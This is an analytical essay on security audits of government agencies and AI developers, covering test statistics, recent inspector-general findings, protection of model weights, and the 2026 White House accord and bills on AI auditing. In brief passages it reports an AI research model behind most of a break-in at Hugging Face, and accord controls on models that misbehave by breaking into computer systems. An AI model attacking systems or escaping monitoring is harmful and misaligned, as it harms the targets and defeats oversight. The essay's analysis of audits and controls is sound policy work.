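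In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 900 have a serious flaw. Testers examine all 1,000, find the flaw in 60 percent of the flawed systems, and never report a flaw that isn't there. They catch 540 flawed systems and miss 360. The 100 sound systems also pass, so 460 systems get a clean result, and 360 of those are flawed. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a serious flaw only from 90 percent to 78 percent.

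With a better test that finds 95 percent of the flaws, the testers miss only 45. Then 145 operators get a clean result, and 31 percent of them have a flawed system. That share is still too high for anyone guarding something irreplaceable, but an operator learns much more from a clean result than with the weaker test.

If *p* is the chance of a flaw before the test and *d* is the chance that the testers find a flaw if there is one, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]. The table gives examples.

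| Chance of a serious flaw before the test | After a clean result, if testers find 60% of flaws | After a clean result, if testers find 95% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 31% |
| 50% | 29% | 5% |
| 10% | 4% | 1% |

The probability that a system was flawed before it was tested matters as much as the quality of the test, and we can't estimate that probability from a biased record. Two people can reasonably disagree about what the same clean report means if one thinks most systems of this kind are flawed and the other doesn't.

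Repeating a mediocre test helps less than one might expect. If the initial chance of a flaw is 90 percent, and each independent test has a 60 percent chance of finding a flaw that exists, the chance of a flaw is still 59 percent after two clean results. After three it is 37 percent, which is still worse than after one clean result from the better test. These figures are optimistic because they assume that each team has a fresh chance of finding what the last team missed. Teams that use the same tools and are barred from the same networks will tend to miss the same things.

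An operator can't tell from a test report what share of a system's flaws the testers found, because nobody knows how many they missed. The operator can estimate this share by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the system, without telling the testers, and counting how many they find. The estimate would apply only to weaknesses like the planted ones.

### Whether the record is out of date

Several of the best-known cases are 15 to 25 years old. Operators could reasonably object that they have learned a lot since Slammer (2003) and agent.btz (2008), and that nobody should judge a network in 2026 by those incidents. Recent government audits are a way to test that objection.

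The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, describes what happened when the government began to check its departments' own accounts of their security. Departments assessed themselves until April 2023. Officials used the data from these self-assessments, which the watchdog calls limited and subjective, to estimate that a quarter of government organisations met the minimum standards in 2022. Under a new scheme called GovAssure, 35 departments then assessed 72 computer systems they considered critical to their most important services, and independent reviewers examined 58 of the systems.

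The reviewers found significant gaps, with several basic controls at a low level across departments, including keeping track of equipment, monitoring for intruders and planning how to respond to an attack. Officials told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high. *Cyber security and resilience* (2025), a guide for audit committees from the same watchdog, the National Audit Office, says more mildly that resilience was lower than earlier estimates. This does not necessarily mean the systems had become worse, because the government had started to measure them properly.

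Selection bias is unlikely to explain these results, because departments picked the systems for their importance, not because they looked weak. The scheme even left out some of the systems most likely to have problems. It excluded at least 228 "legacy" systems, which are outdated but still in use, because many of the recommended controls would not apply to them. Departments rated 63 of these as high-risk. The watchdog also did not examine systems classified as secret or above, so its report does not show whether those are any better.

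The US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general published two audits in autumn 2026 that resembled audits from a decade earlier. One concerned Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency. According to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*, all of the agency's more than 76,000 network users could reach one highly privileged account. Any of them could have changed passwords, permissions and security settings, or taken over accounts with access to sensitive data. *DHS OIG Finds CBP IT Access Control Deficiencies* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the auditors also found more than 100 ways for users to gain an administrator's powers without authorisation.

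CBP had not promptly disabled 20 percent of the accounts of departed employees in the auditors' sample, and 17 percent of the employees who had moved to new positions kept access they no longer needed. The agency also could not identify all its privileged accounts. It blamed human error and difficulty tracking changes to access over time.

The other audit covered the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers. The auditors found some controls in place, but the agency had not secured its privileged accounts or reviewed access every year (Wilkinson, 2026, *TSA's weak IT access controls increased likelihood of 'catastrophic damage,' watchdog finds*). They blamed inadequate policies and shortages of staff, money and time. It was their fifth audit of access controls in the department. HSToday's *Summary of Selected DHS Components That Did Not Consistently Restrict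 Access* describes similar failings at the immigration service, the disaster relief agency and the immigration enforcement agency. Those three had also skipped some required security settings and updates because they worried about disrupting operations.

The five audited agencies are not a random sample either, but the department has few others of their size, so it would be hard to find five unrepresentative ones. Their similar results are good evidence that poor control of accounts is a general problem in that department, but weaker evidence about other organizations.

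Other recent findings are less detailed. In July 2026 the US Postal Service's inspector general issued an alert about insufficient access controls on the computer system that manages entry to postal buildings (USPS OIG, *ePACS Access Controls*, 2026). In October, DiMolfetta reported that GAO would examine a summer hack of a Department of Homeland Security network (*Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents*, 2026). So intruders, not only auditors, are getting into government systems.

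Long-running federal indicators don't show whether information security is improving. GAO has rated it a high-risk area across the US government since 1997, and an unchanged rating is consistent with either slow progress or none. Federal agencies reported 32,211 security incidents in the 2023 fiscal year, but agencies also report more incidents when they get better at detecting them.

The details of the old cases are out of date, but their causes persist. In 2008 the Pentagon could not count its computers, and in 2024 British departments were still struggling to keep track of theirs. The audits also show some progress. The British government now sends independent reviewers, and auditors of US Customs and Border Protection carried out penetration tests.

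### How AI developers differ

AI developers have an advantage over the organisations in these audits. Their most valuable files, the weights of frontier models, are so large that limiting outgoing data gives developers time to notice a theft. Nobody can print the weights or copy them by hand, as Teixeira could with secrets.

AI developers also have newer equipment. They write much of their own software and can often change it the same day, while a waterworks may run controllers that are 30 years old and a weapon programme may need months to test a software update. The largest AI companies can also pay what skilled defenders ask. In British central government, one in three cyber security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24, and departments blamed low salaries and slow recruitment.

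Other differences make AI developers' job harder. A developer that sells access to a model has to keep the weights on machines that answer requests from the internet. The draft SL5 standard would put training and internal use behind an air gap, but no company can do that with a model its customers use online. Researchers also need to work with the models, and they move between projects. CBP's employees tended to keep access they should have lost when they made similar moves.

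AI developers' systems also change from week to week. A weapon's design may stay much the same for years after a test, so the result remains useful. CBP's auditors finished their work in December 2025 and published their report the following September. If they had audited an AI developer, much of what they described would no longer have existed by publication, and the developer could easily have fixed old flaws or introduced new ones.

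AI developers also face more capable attackers than most of the organisations in the record. Foreign intelligence services will probably give frontier weights their full attention, which they may never give to a voting machine in a Californian county or a waterworks in Florida. Even an unbiased failure rate from the earlier cases would therefore not apply to AI developers, since both the defences and the attackers are different.

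The same causes of failure seem to apply to AI developers, and the best evidence comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic overlooked an internet connection, contractors obtained a credential they should not have had, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert. None of these failures had much to do with how advanced the technology was. The reviews reported in December 2026 add a different kind of evidence because they concern theft by outsiders.

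### AI as attacker and defender

AI makes old test results less valuable. An attacker who has a model like Mythos may find in hours flaws that a team in 2022 would have missed in a month of testing. In the earlier example, a test that found 95 percent of the flaws a likely attacker could use at the time might cover only 60 percent of the flaws such an attacker could use now.

The same models can improve the tests. Defenders have the source code and permission to scan everything, and they can run a new model before their adversaries do if its developer gives them early access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing relies on this head start. AI can also help defenders notice an intruder, as it did at Hugging Face.

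But someone still has to repair each flaw, and a model that finds flaws quickly can give the people who maintain the software more work than they can handle.

Maintainers are better off knowing about flaws, but the weapon programme that had corrected only 1 of 20 known vulnerabilities did not need help finding more. If attackers' models independently find the same flaws, attackers may already know about any that remain unrepaired.

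AI has also begun to affect the mathematics behind encryption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the NSA had urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House said that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These statements can both be true, because replacing encryption takes so long that users have to start before the danger arrives. An AI developer can replace a cipher on its own servers much faster than a police force can replace its radios.

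AI probably helps whoever can act fastest on what it finds. That favours attackers over a government department with outdated systems and vacant posts. It is less clear who has the advantage when the target is an AI developer with modern software and many engineers, although the developer also depends on chips and open-source programs that other people have to fix.

### What an outside audit would need

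The companies can't settle whether they are secure by publishing more about their security, because readers would still have to trust them. Outside auditors could help if the terms of the audit let them find what is wrong. In the earlier example, those terms account for the entire increase in the detection rate from 60 to 95 percent.

Auditors first need access. Anthropic objected to the reviews reported in December because the reviewers had not seen its internal systems, and it can meet that objection by showing those systems to the next reviewers. Rein and Kaufman's findings at OpenAI suggest what reviewers can learn with such access. An auditor of model weight security would need to see the logs, the list of everyone with access to the weights, and the unredacted version of documents like Anthropic's Risk Report.

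Even auditors with a government's backing meet resistance. The US Secret Service delayed its inspector general's access to two systems by more than 130 days, which limited the analysis, according to FedScoop. The agency replied that it did not have to provide the information through direct access. Biometric Update's *Inspector general finds CBP let migrants enter US with fake ID documents* reported that, in another audit, CBP refused the same inspector general's office direct, read-only access to a reporting tool. A private auditor whose client can end the contract is in a weaker position. The contract should therefore specify what access the auditor will get and by when, and the auditor should report any refusal.

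The right length for an audit is harder to specify. CBP's auditors took about 14 months, while most of the weapon tests lasted days or weeks. A long audit finds more, but its findings go out of date at a company that changes its systems every week. A permanent team of outside auditors would avoid this, although people who spend years at a company may come to see its problems the way its staff do. Replacing the auditors every year or two would reduce that risk.

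Audits of AI developers should cover model weights, control infrastructure and suppliers, since a cloud company may hold the weights and a testing company may run the sandbox. Auditors should say which attackers they considered, and test whether anyone acts on an alert, which is where the response failed at Y-12 and at OpenAI. CBP's auditors combined document checks and interviews with penetration tests. AI developers need a similar mixture, because a document check can find accounts that should no longer exist and a penetration test can show what someone could do with them.

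Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, warns that customers might take a favourable report from a narrow audit as an endorsement of the whole system, even if the main risks were outside the audit's scope (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She would also question the objectivity of a firm that assessed controls it had helped to design, and she wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before work begins. Schellman sells AI audits, so she has an interest in rules that favour established firms. Her advice is still sound, and California's voting machines are a good example of the misunderstanding she describes.

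Auditors also need to check again after an audit. When CBP said it had improved its monitoring of access controls, the inspector general kept the recommendation on monitoring open until the agency could demonstrate the new alerts and procedures. It closed another recommendation only after receiving evidence that the agency had removed the excessive privileges. AI developers would need such checks more often. Desai mentions a joint offering by the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests would still leave many weekly changes unexamined, so a developer should also arrange a test whenever it makes a major change, such as moving weights to another company's data centre.

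Auditors can publish useful results without helping attackers if they keep the details of each flaw confidential. A public summary could state the scope, the attackers considered, the time spent, any access refused, the number of serious findings, and how many of them remain open. It should be published whether the results are good or bad. If every large developer did this for several years, the public would have a set of results that nobody chose for being alarming or reassuring, which the historical record lacks.

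### What six companies have agreed to

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models with internal controls, give an internal team the power to check these controls, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

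The third commitment is better worded than many older standards. It requires the auditor to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", so a list of controls on paper should not be enough. At the missile defence sites and Y-12, controls that existed on paper were not operating as intended.

The accord's controls concern what the models can do and whether they misbehave, for example by breaking into computer systems. That covers much of the control infrastructure. But a company could satisfy the auditor's clause without anyone examining how well it protects its weights from theft, which was the subject of the reviews that worried officials in December.

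The companies accepted dates for these commitments on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

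The auditors will have to work quickly to contribute to that first meeting. They may start up to a month before the minimum standards exist, and they have no deadline for finishing. The board committee could therefore meet on time and review compliance without any results from an outside auditor. Outsiders will at least be able to check whether a company has named an auditor by the January deadline.

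Desai points out that the accord also does not define who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could keep its promise with a year of hostile testing and another with a short review of documents. The published deadlines do not settle questions of access, retesting or publication.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the developers' accord with the White House "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump also said that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. He is partly right, because few people outside the companies have the skills. But auditors can check for an open internet connection or a former employee's account without understanding how a model works, and many of the failures on record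 were of this kind.

The board committee may be the most useful part. Duball mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor who reports to independent directors can take such warnings directly to them, bypassing managers who want to proceed.

### Bills before Congress

Critics of the accord want legal requirements. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations argued in a letter to the Senate dated 16 September, before the accord, that voluntary transparency extends only as far as the companies allow (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory and to let the government set enforceable safety standards.

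Requiring audits by law would help most with access, because a company could no longer refuse an audit or choose a lenient auditor. It would not guarantee a good audit. California required voting machines to be approved, but the approved machines had barely been tested for security. If a law requires only a certificate, companies will buy the cheapest acceptable one.

Congress has considered audits several times in 2026. In June a bipartisan House group proposed the Great American AI Act, which would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The bill would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor,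 according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

By early December there were three more ambitious proposals. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call the MONITOR Act a full licensing regime, because a developer would need approval before releasing a model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

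Approval before release would come too late for some of the problems in the record. OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and a thief could copy weights at any time after training. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a security audit would need, because it would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see systems as they change and would not depend on the developer for their fees. However, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.
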